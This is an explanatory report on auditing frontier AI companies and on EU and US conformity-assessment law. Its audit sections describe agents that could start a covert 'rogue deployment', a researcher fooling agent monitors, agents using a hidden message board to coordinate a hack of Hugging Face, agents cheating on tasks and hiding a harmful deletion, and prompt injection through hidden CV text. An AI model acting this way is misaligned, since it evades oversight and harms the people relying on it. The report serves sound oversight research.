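More access doesn't help if the auditor examines the wrong things. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can be right about what it examined and still leave readers with a false picture of the company.

An auditor might examine only the company's best-behaved system. Developers keep many models, including research versions, previews for partners, custom versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favourable report on the flagship product is no evidence about the others. Internal models are a particular worry. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not deployed safeguards on these models.

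Configuration drift makes a finding out of date even if the audited model stays the same. A company can add a tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Suppose after the audit the CV company lets its model open links in applications. The weights are identical, but a sentence hidden in an application can now send the model to a page the applicant controls.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse to write a complete cyberattack, yet someone could use several accounts to ask it harmless-looking questions and assemble the attack from the answers. Researchers have demonstrated this method, and Brundage and colleagues say it has since appeared in real misuse. An auditor who tests only the model could also overstate the danger, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

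Finally, a company that protects its product well can still leave its model weights exposed. Its public service may have strict logins, usage limits and staff who watch for abuse, while copies of the weights sit on poorly guarded research machines where none of those controls apply. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

This last error seems the most serious for a security assessment, because the public product is the easiest thing for an outsider to test and, in this case, the least informative. An audit of the whole company would avoid all four errors, but it costs more and needs much more access. Auditors with a narrower scope can at least list the models, settings and sites that their conclusion does not cover.

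### What outsiders could see by the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025. They looked at seven aspects:

- **Reporting:** Companies published little about methods, and some did not name their evaluators.
- **Access:** Most evaluators had only black-box access.
- **Rigour:** Quality varied widely, and evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days.
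- **Standardisation:** Each company negotiated its own confidential contracts.
- **Continuous monitoring:** Evaluators took one-off snapshots, and companies often changed their systems afterwards.
- **Scope:** Most work covered models, with little on security controls, management or safety culture.
- **Scale and independence:** A few developers took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill.

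Where published evidence was missing, the survey relied on its authors' experience. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the practice well but also stand to gain from more auditing. Their account is consistent with the published evidence, at least on access.

The deepest private assessments of the time were narrow in scope. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage something on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other internal material, and agreed. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)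 among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR mostly checked an argument that Anthropic had written, using evidence that Anthropic had supplied. Such a review can expose weak reasoning, and a reviewer who sees the full text can judge whether the redactions are fair. But this kind of review is much less likely to expose a problem that the company has missed or left out.

OpenAI also had outsiders review its safety work for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. Once weights are public, anyone can download and retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies, so protecting the weights from theft no longer matters. The assessor instead has to judge, before release, how dangerous the model could become if someone set out to remove its safeguards. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues say that much of their framework does not suit such models.

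The British and American government institutes had some of the best access. In a few pre-release tests, developers showed them chains of thought and internal documents. But outsiders have little way to judge what such tests establish if the criteria are secret. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but chose not to publish it.

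### Deeper audits in 2026

METR (2026) was still reviewing companies' own documents in March, when it published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time, however, it found several supporting claims weak and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR had the unredacted report, but it still relied partly on publicly available evidence that did not exist before the release.

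In a broader assessment between 16 February and 16 March, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also provided non-public information on how they used and monitored AI agents. METR asked about the models each company used internally, whether or not it planned to sell them, which avoids the error of auditing only the best-behaved product.

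METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have made the deployment very hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the deeper access allowed METR to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

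One part of the evidence could not have been collected from outside. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a rogue agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find the monitors very difficult to beat, because they need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. That inference holds only if companies keep reading the reasoning and models keep needing to write it out.

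The project's terms limited what the public could learn. Any company could withdraw without explanation before it approved the release of its information, so readers would not have known if one had left after a bad result. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public facts, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its main question. It acknowledged these limits and wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

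In the summer METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a days-long hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time. The prominent blogger thezvi compared the two in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He judged that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and that METR's was far more revealing. He is one reader with strong views on AI risk, but he was able to compare two accounts of the same event within days of each other, which is rarely possible.

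Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch models during training and follow decisions as people made them. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

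In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

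A good audit requires more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Her company was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but her point is sound because nobody else can repeat the work if only six people can see the evidence.

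METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to keep out confidential details that could speed up other AI developers. The assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk.

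The redactions are a bigger problem because much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and readers cannot check whether another expert would have interpreted it differently. They now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the models, but readers still cannot see the evidence themselves.

METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. An outsider with access only to the public model would have struggled to raise that objection.

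The four-company project fell somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2 under the January definitions. It covered whole companies and their internal models, but the assessment window was one month. The arrangement that began in October could reach AAL-2 or higher if it lasts, since the higher levels require months or years of work.

The record has a large gap on security. In 2026, METR mainly asked what AI agents might do inside a company and how quickly AI was accelerating research. Answering those questions doesn't show whether a criminal or a foreign government could copy the weights. A company could do well in all of METR's assessments and still make the fourth error, guarding its product better than its models.

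### What outside testing reveals about models

Assessors can learn a good deal without any special access. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of safety tests that it writes itself, with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The company keeps the questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

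OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With only 25 scenarios, the choice of tasks could explain a gap of a percentage point or two, but not one this large. A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised would have good reason to care about this difference, and would be unlikely to learn of it from the models' advertising.

The results also vary within one company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a cheating rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor who examined only Neon and described the result as "Google's cheating rate" would badly understate the rate for the other two models.

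A misuse rate measured per attempt can understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards and obtains help with chemical weapons. The figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, about four times as high. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra (1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51) and a 95% chance against Neon, which is less than twice as high. Attackers who adapt would probably do better against both models.

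In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, which gives a rough idea of how common the necessary skill is.

Gray Swan's scores describe models that anyone can use. They do not establish who can copy a model's weights, what safeguards apply to the versions staff use internally, or whether managers would delay a release after a bad result. A developer could have an excellent score and weak internal security, or the reverse. A tracker that covers many developers in the same way is better for comparing products than a deep audit of one company, but it can't replace such an audit.

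### The case against deep access

Companies have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. Training methods and plans for computing power are valuable trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several rivals could carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Some information is dangerous in itself, such as detailed instructions for getting around a safeguard. Privacy law may restrict who can see training data, and export controls may bar auditors of some nationalities from certain documents.

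Every outsider with access gives thieves another way in. An attacker who cannot break into a frontier developer might find it easier to break into a small non-profit that holds the developer's security reports. In the worst case, those reports could help the attacker steal the model weights whose protection the audit was meant to check.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored, company-issued laptops, so that sensitive material stays under the company's control. A few members of the team could see the most secret material under strict confidentiality agreements, with different auditors examining different parts. Companies already use a similar arrangement before mergers, when a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential figures but takes no part in business decisions that could benefit from them.

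In a secure computing environment, an auditor could test a model without being able to copy it, and the company would not see the test questions, which it might otherwise use in training. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with a secure mode built into Nvidia chips, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

These measures protect against theft of the weights better than they protect trade secrets. Six extra people on company laptops add little to the risk from a developer's own staff, while a copy of the weights on an auditor's server would add a great deal. But an auditor has to understand trade secrets to do the job and can't forget them afterwards. Redaction keeps them from competitors, but METR's November assessment showed that it can also hide the most useful evidence from the public.

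Cost is the other objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Those sums are small for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The cost would be a much greater burden for a small developer near the frontier, which is one reason to match the level of assurance to the harm a mistaken audit could cause.

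A company can also use any of these objections as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when they cannot get the evidence they need. AI auditors may find this hard while access is voluntary. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of its four-company project and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

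## How do mandatory conformity procedures work in regulated product markets?

EU law can require makers of products such as lifts, pressure vessels and pacemakers to submit to an outside examination, and a manufacturer that refuses a required examination may not sell the product in the EU. AI companies, by contrast, can decide whether to let METR evaluate their systems.

Most EU product laws follow the New Legislative Framework, a common pattern that dates from 2008. The European Commission (2025) counts 30 legal acts aligned with it, and the AI Act borrows its structure. *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2008) is the template, a set of standard clauses and procedures for lawmakers to copy into each new product law. Lawmakers may depart from it if a sector needs something different. The Decision places no duties on manufacturers until a product law adopts its clauses.

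### From legal requirement to CE mark

An electric kettle goes through the simplest version of the process. Lawmakers first set essential requirements, which state the results a product must achieve. For example, a kettle must not give its user an electric shock, but the law does not specify how thick its insulation must be. Older European laws often specified such details, an approach that the European Commission's *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) calls the "Old Approach". Governments could take years to agree on these details.

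The details now come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A standard for kettles may limit how hot the handle gets and how much current leaks. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a kettle that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show it doesn't.

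A maker can meet the requirements without following the standard, but then has to describe its solution and prove that it works. If a national government thinks a standard falls short of the law, it can object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

This arrangement gives standards committees much of the practical power to decide what a law requires, and they work slowly. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that a standard takes six years on average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut this to four years. One change would clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when no suitable standard exists.

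Industry groups dislike common specifications because they want industry to keep leading standard-setting. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a June 2026 compromise on a group of existing product laws. Under the compromise, the Commission may write common specifications without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and its power to write them lasts 48 months. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants to go much further and replace the current system with a permanent body of experts inside the Commission.

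Whether or not it follows a standard, the kettle maker compiles a technical file containing drawings, a risk analysis, calculations, test reports and a list of any standards it used. It then completes the procedure the law requires, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the kettle. By signing, it takes full responsibility for the product's compliance. It must keep the documents available to authorities for ten years after the product goes on sale.

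The CE mark on a kettle records only the maker's own declaration. If a notified body took part in checking production, its identification number appears after the mark. A product can carry the mark without a number even if a notified body approved its design, so a buyer cannot tell from the mark alone whether an outside body was involved.

National authorities check products after they go on sale. They can demand the technical file, test the product and order a repair, withdrawal or recall. They can also act against a product that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous.

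In practice, authorities check very little of what is sold. Ashton reports 102 product checks per million inhabitants in 2024, or roughly 46,000 for the whole EU. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imported items, about one in 12,000. The rate had been 203 per million in 2022, and it fell because the number of parcels from online shops grew rapidly. In spring 2025, authorities targeted toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules and 84% of those tested in a laboratory were dangerous. Officials already suspected these goods, so the rates are a poor guide to toys in general. With so few checks, a manufacturer who knowingly signs a false declaration has a good chance of avoiding inspection.

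### The modules

The prescribed procedure consists of one or more "modules", each identified by a letter. The European Commission's *Differences between conformity assessment modules* (2008) says the aim is to have as few procedures as possible while leaving enough choice for very different products. Lawmakers choose modules for each type of product according to its risks, and often let the manufacturer pick from two or three.

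| Module | What is examined | Must an outsider take part? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | No |
| B | Design | Yes |
| C | Whether production matches the design approved under B | No |
| D | Quality system for production and final testing | Yes |
| E | Quality system for final inspection and testing only | Yes |
| F | The finished products, all of them or a statistical sample | Yes |
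| G | A single unit, such as a custom-built machine | Yes |
| H | Quality system for design, production and testing | Yes |
| H1 | The same quality system, plus the design of the product | Yes |

Module B covers only the design, so lawmakers pair it with C, D, E or F to cover production. Modules A, G, H and H1 cover both stages.

Modules A and C also have stricter versions (A1, A2, C1 and C2) with supervised product tests. But the manufacturer can often choose either a notified body or an "accredited in-house body" to do the testing. An in-house body is a separate department of the manufacturer that has its own accreditation and takes no part in designing or making the product. Under ISO's definitions, its work is still a first-party assessment.

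**Module A, internal production control,** is the procedure used for products such as kettles. The manufacturer analyses the risks, compiles the technical file, controls its own production and signs the declaration of conformity. It may pay a commercial laboratory for tests, but the laboratory has no power to stop the sale. The AI Act's internal control is the same kind of procedure.

**Module B (type examination)** is part of the procedure for climbing harnesses because a faulty harness can kill. The manufacturer chooses one notified body to apply to and declares that it hasn't applied to any other. It sends the technical file, supporting evidence and, where required, sample harnesses. If the manufacturer followed harmonised standards, the notified body checks that it applied them correctly. Otherwise, the notified body must judge whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential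 requirements.

The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. It also writes an evaluation report, which, apart from meeting its duties to the authorities, it may release only with the manufacturer's agreement. A climber can therefore learn that the harness passed but not how narrowly. METR's redacted assessments of AI companies are more informative than a pass result alone.

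A certificate under module B applies to one design. The manufacturer needs additional approval for any design change that could affect safety, such as a change to a buckle. The notified body must keep up with technical progress and tell the manufacturer if the approved design may no longer be good enough. For production, EU law on protective equipment requires either product checks by a notified body at random intervals (module C2) or an audited quality system (module D).

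The amount of testing under module B depends on the product law. The European Parliament and Council allow three forms of examination: of a complete specimen, of documents plus specimens of critical parts, or of documents alone. When only documents are examined, a notified body can approve a design without handling the product.

**Module H1, full quality assurance plus design examination,** is one option for high-risk pressure equipment, such as some industrial boilers. The notified body assesses how the company designs, makes and tests its boilers. The body's audit team must include someone with experience of the technology and must visit the company's premises. The notified body also examines the boiler's design and issues a separate certificate for it.

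After approval, the notified body audits the company periodically. It may also make unannounced visits and test products during them. The company must report any planned change to its quality system, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. The company also needs the notified body's approval for design changes that might affect conformity.

H1 involves the most examination, but not necessarily the most testing by outsiders. The Decision lets the manufacturer support its design with test results from its own laboratory and doesn't require the notified body to repeat the tests. Relying on the manufacturer's tests may be adequate for a boiler, because engineers know how steel behaves under pressure. It is weaker for security, because the people who built a product often fail to imagine how somebody would attack it.

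### How a notified body gets its authority and its money

A testing company that wants to become a notified body usually starts with accreditation. The national accreditation body checks it against one or more international standards, depending on the work it wants to do:

- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. It covers how they evaluate a product, who takes the decision and how they protect their impartiality.
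- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that audit and certify management systems, such as the quality system in module H.
- ISO/IEC 17020 governs inspection bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17025 governs testing and calibration laboratories. It covers matters such as valid methods, calibrated instruments and the uncertainty of a measurement.

A body that offers H1 may need more than one of these, because it judges designs as well as quality systems.

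The company next applies to its country's notifying authority, naming the products and modules it wants to cover. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it proved its competence in another way. If nobody objects, the company can work for manufacturers anywhere in the EU under that law. The Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list.

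The notifying authority must keep monitoring the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status. If it withdraws the status, it must arrange for another notified body to take over the files or keep them available to the authorities. The Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence and ask the country to act, but the Decision does not allow the Commission to remove the body.

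Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, which creates a conflict of interest that the European Parliament and Council have tried to limit. A notified body must be independent of the product's makers, sellers and users, and it must not offer consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. The pay of its managers and assessors must not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results.

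The last rule removes a personal incentive to approve a bad product, but not the company's incentive. A notified body known for refusing certificates may lose customers to a more lenient one. To make it harder for manufacturers to shop around, each notified body must tell the others about the certificates it has refused or withdrawn. A rejected manufacturer can still apply elsewhere, but the next assessor should know about the refusal. The Commission seems to consider the existing safeguards insufficient, since its 2025 consultation on revising the framework listed "inadequate practices of notified bodies" among the problems to address.

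### An insulin pump goes through assessment

The EU's medical device law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, uses adapted versions of the modules. It sorts devices into four main classes by risk, and the manufacturer initially classifies each device.

| Class | Example | What a notified body examines before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchair | Nothing, with exceptions for sterile devices, measuring devices and reusable surgical instruments |
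| IIa | Hearing aid | The quality system, and the files of sample devices from each broad category |
| IIb | Insulin pump that the patient controls | The quality system, and the files of sample devices from each narrower group |
| III | Insulin pump that sets its own dose | The quality system, and the file of every device |

An insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose without waiting for the patient may contain the same motor and tubing as a pump the patient controls. But a software error in the automatic pump could cause an overdose, so EU law puts such "closed-loop" devices in class III.

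Suppose a company has designed the simpler pump. It compiles a technical file with its risk analysis, software tests and clinical evidence. The law also requires protection against unauthorised access, so the file should cover a stranger trying to command the pump by radio. The company then applies to a notified body designated for this kind of device. In the medical field, the national authority assesses each candidate body together with experts from the Commission and other member states before designation.

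The notified body audits the company and reviews the file. Its assessors may ask several rounds of questions, for instance about how the alarm works when the tube is blocked. Because the pump delivers a medicine, a new model may also have to go before an expert panel set up by the Commission. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion on the notified body's clinical assessment, and 60 days in total to deliver it. The notified body can depart from the opinion but must justify doing so in writing.

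If the assessment succeeds, the company gets certificates that last up to five years. In December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that limit. The notified body audits the company at least once a year and must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Lawmakers tightened the rule on unannounced visits after the PIP breast implant scandal. The company must also report serious incidents and collect data from patients who use the pump.

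If the company later adds closed-loop dosing, the pump moves to class III. The notified body must then review the complete file for that model instead of relying on a sample from the group.

The industry association MedTech Europe reported in 2022 that certification under the new law took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as under the old one. That figure may overstate the normal wait, because the association's members want lighter rules and many existing devices needed new certificates at once that year. Notified bodies have to publish their standard fees. They commonly charge by the hour or day, so an applicant with a poor file pays for every extra round of questions.

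### Compulsory security under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies the same framework to the security of hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules. Of the general product laws, the Act comes closest to requiring a security assessment.

Manufacturers may not release a product with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. They must also ship it with secure default settings, limit unauthorised access, test its security regularly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The conformity procedure depends on the product's class.

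| Class | Examples | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Computer games, word processors, hard drives | Module A is enough |
| Important, class I | Password managers, routers, smart door locks | Module A if the maker has applied harmonised standards; otherwise B with C, or H |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant microprocessors | B with C, or H, or a European security certificate |
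| Critical | Smart cards, gateways for smart electricity meters | As for class II, unless the Commission makes a European certificate compulsory |

When the Commission proposed the law, it expected about 90% of products to fall into the default class. Most makers will therefore assess the security of their own products. They can still choose an outside assessment, and Eurosmart (2025), an association of digital security companies, notes that module H is open to any product the law covers.

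Makers of Class I products, such as routers, can assess their own products only if a suitable standard is ready when the product goes on sale. Otherwise, they need a notified body. Delays in the standards committees therefore increase demand for notified bodies, which may themselves be waiting for a standard to test against.

Manufacturers of Class II products always need a third-party assessment. If they choose a European certificate, its assurance level must be at least "substantial", according to the text of the law on Springlex (2024). "Substantial" is the middle of three levels and covers attackers with limited skills and resources, so it does not guarantee that the product can resist a foreign intelligence service.

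CRA Guide's *Product categories* explains that, as an exception, important products that are free and open-source software can use module A if their technical documentation is public. This is presumably because outsiders can then examine the product themselves, although the law cannot guarantee that anyone will.

The law also adapts module B to software. Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures* shows that the notified body examines how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as well as how it designed the product. A firewall secure on the day of sale may have a serious flaw a month later, so the maker's ability to find and repair flaws matters as much as the first test. An update that only improves security normally doesn't count as a substantial modification, so the maker can release it without repeating the procedure.

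Module H places still more responsibility on the manufacturer, because the notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system rather than each product. Eurosmart stresses that the manufacturer's duties continue after the first assessment. For a company that updates many products every month, system approval is more practical than a new examination of each product, but the notified body sees less of any one product.

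The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and the other duties are arriving in stages:

- **11 June 2026:** the rules on designating notified bodies began to apply.
- **11 September 2026:** manufacturers had to start reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced the start of these duties. A first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.
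- **11 December 2027:** the security requirements and conformity procedures apply in full.

The reporting duty also covers products already on sale, but the other requirements apply to products sold before December 2027 only if the maker substantially changes them, so many insecure devices will remain in use for years.

### The American alternative, where the state decides

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, decides whether most higher-risk medical devices can be sold. A manufacturer that expects a difficult review can't choose another reviewer. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale.

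An insulin pump that the patient controls is usually class II. Its maker submits a 510(k) notification to show that the pump is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The FDA compares the two devices' purposes and technology and asks for tests where they differ. This is faster than assessing a device without a comparison, but a new pump can have the same weaknesses as the older one.

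Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The maker has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and the FDA normally inspects the factory.

The agency aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days and has 180 days for a premarket approval, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the standard fees were $26,067 for a 510(k) and $579,272 for a premarket approval, with large discounts for small businesses. Unlike a notified body's bill, these fees don't depend on how difficult the application is.

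American and European officials can also classify the same technology differently. The first insulin pump in the United States that automatically adjusted its background dose went through premarket approval in 2016. Three years later, the FDA created a class II category for dosing software that works with compatible pumps and sensors, so later versions can use the cheaper 510(k) route. Europe keeps closed-loop pumps in class III.

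The FDA has had explicit powers over medical device cybersecurity since 2023. The maker of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. In its guidance, the FDA also recommends submitting penetration test reports that state how independent the testers were. The agency can refuse an application that lacks the required security information, but the law doesn't require the maker to hire an outside tester.

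State review removes the competition for customers that might tempt a notified body to be lenient, but the FDA still relies mostly on evidence from the manufacturer, and industry fees pay for part of its work. It also lets accredited private organisations carry out the initial review of some lower-risk devices, though it makes the final decision.

The EU could adopt a similar arrangement within its existing framework. The European Parliament and Council let lawmakers assign conformity assessment to public authorities as well as to manufacturers or notified bodies. If those authorities relied on outside experts for the technical work, the experts would have to meet the same criteria as notified bodies.

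## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems, and when must an outsider check?

The AI Act lets the providers of most systems on its Annex III list check their own work. An outsider has to check some biometric systems and the AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 43 determines which procedure a system follows. The European Parliament and the Council amended part of that article in July 2026, in the same law that postponed the high-risk rules.

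The requirements for the system itself do not depend on who checks it. A provider has to:

- find and reduce the system's risks, and keep doing so after it goes on sale
- use training and test data that suit the purpose, and look for bias in them
- write technical documentation that an authority can follow
- make the system keep automatic logs
- give customers instructions that explain its limits
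- let a person oversee the system and overrule it
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unusual inputs. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit the risk that it learns from its own biased outputs. Cybersecurity here means resisting outsiders' attempts to alter the system, for example by poisoning its training data.

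The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. For example, it doesn't set a limit on how often hidden text in a CV can fool a screening tool. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but they are late.

### Which systems need an outsider

| System | Procedure | If there are no official standards or common specifications |
|---|---|---|
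| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring | Internal control | Still internal control |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has fully applied the standards or specifications | A notified body |
| Regulated product whose own law always requires a notified body | That law's procedure, with the AI requirements added | No change |
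| Regulated product whose own law lets makers who follow standards assess themselves | That law's procedure, including self-assessment if the maker also follows standards or specifications for AI | The maker loses the option of self-assessment |

Under Article 43, missing standards make a notified body mandatory in only one of the eight areas in Annex III, biometrics. Providers in the other seven areas must use internal control whether or not standards exist, since the paragraph that covers them doesn't mention standards.

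The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), supports this reading. It lists codes for recording what each notified body may assess. The codes cover regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but not recruitment, education or credit.

That mistaken claim is partly true for regulated products. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body by following the product's standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use this option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements. Until those exist, the manufacturer cannot use it.

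The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. Parliament or the Council can then block the change within three months. Lawmakers presented the current limit on outside checks as suitable for the Act's first phase.

### The CV-screening tool

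Recruitment falls under point 4 of Annex III, so the small company that sells the CV-screening tool must use internal control. The company counts as the provider because it sells the tool under its own name, even though it rents the language model inside it. The model's supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the company. Since the amendment, a supplier that breaks this duty risks a fine.

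The EU AI Act's *Annex VI* takes up less than a page and contains three checks:

1. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. For Article 15, this means confirming that it has written procedures for testing the tool before and after release and for dealing with security incidents.
2. It examines the technical documentation and judges whether the tool meets the requirements. The documentation must include the accuracy measures, dated and signed test reports, and a description of the security measures.
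3. It verifies that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. If the file states that two engineers review every change to the tool's instructions, someone should check that they do.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

Annex VI does not require the company to hire a tester, try hidden text in CVs or run a minimum number of trials. The company could sign the same declaration after running three attacks as after running 300 varied ones and fixing whatever failed, and the retailer that buys the tool would see no difference. A company that breaks its duties as a provider risks a fine only if an authority checks. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for a small firm.

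Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control also includes only a one-time check of the quality management system. The company must keep monitoring its tool, but nobody has to check later whether it does. The amendment did not change this. It lets small companies simplify their technical documentation and, if they don't belong to a larger group, parts of their quality management system.

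The company has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. A yearly switch to the supplier's newest model may not count if the original file describes it. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, an auditor's finding about the old model would lapse as soon as the new one arrived.

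The company may also avoid the procedure altogether, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect. Under the recitals, or explanatory notes, of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), one unit sold before the deadline is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without any conformity assessment, provided its design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

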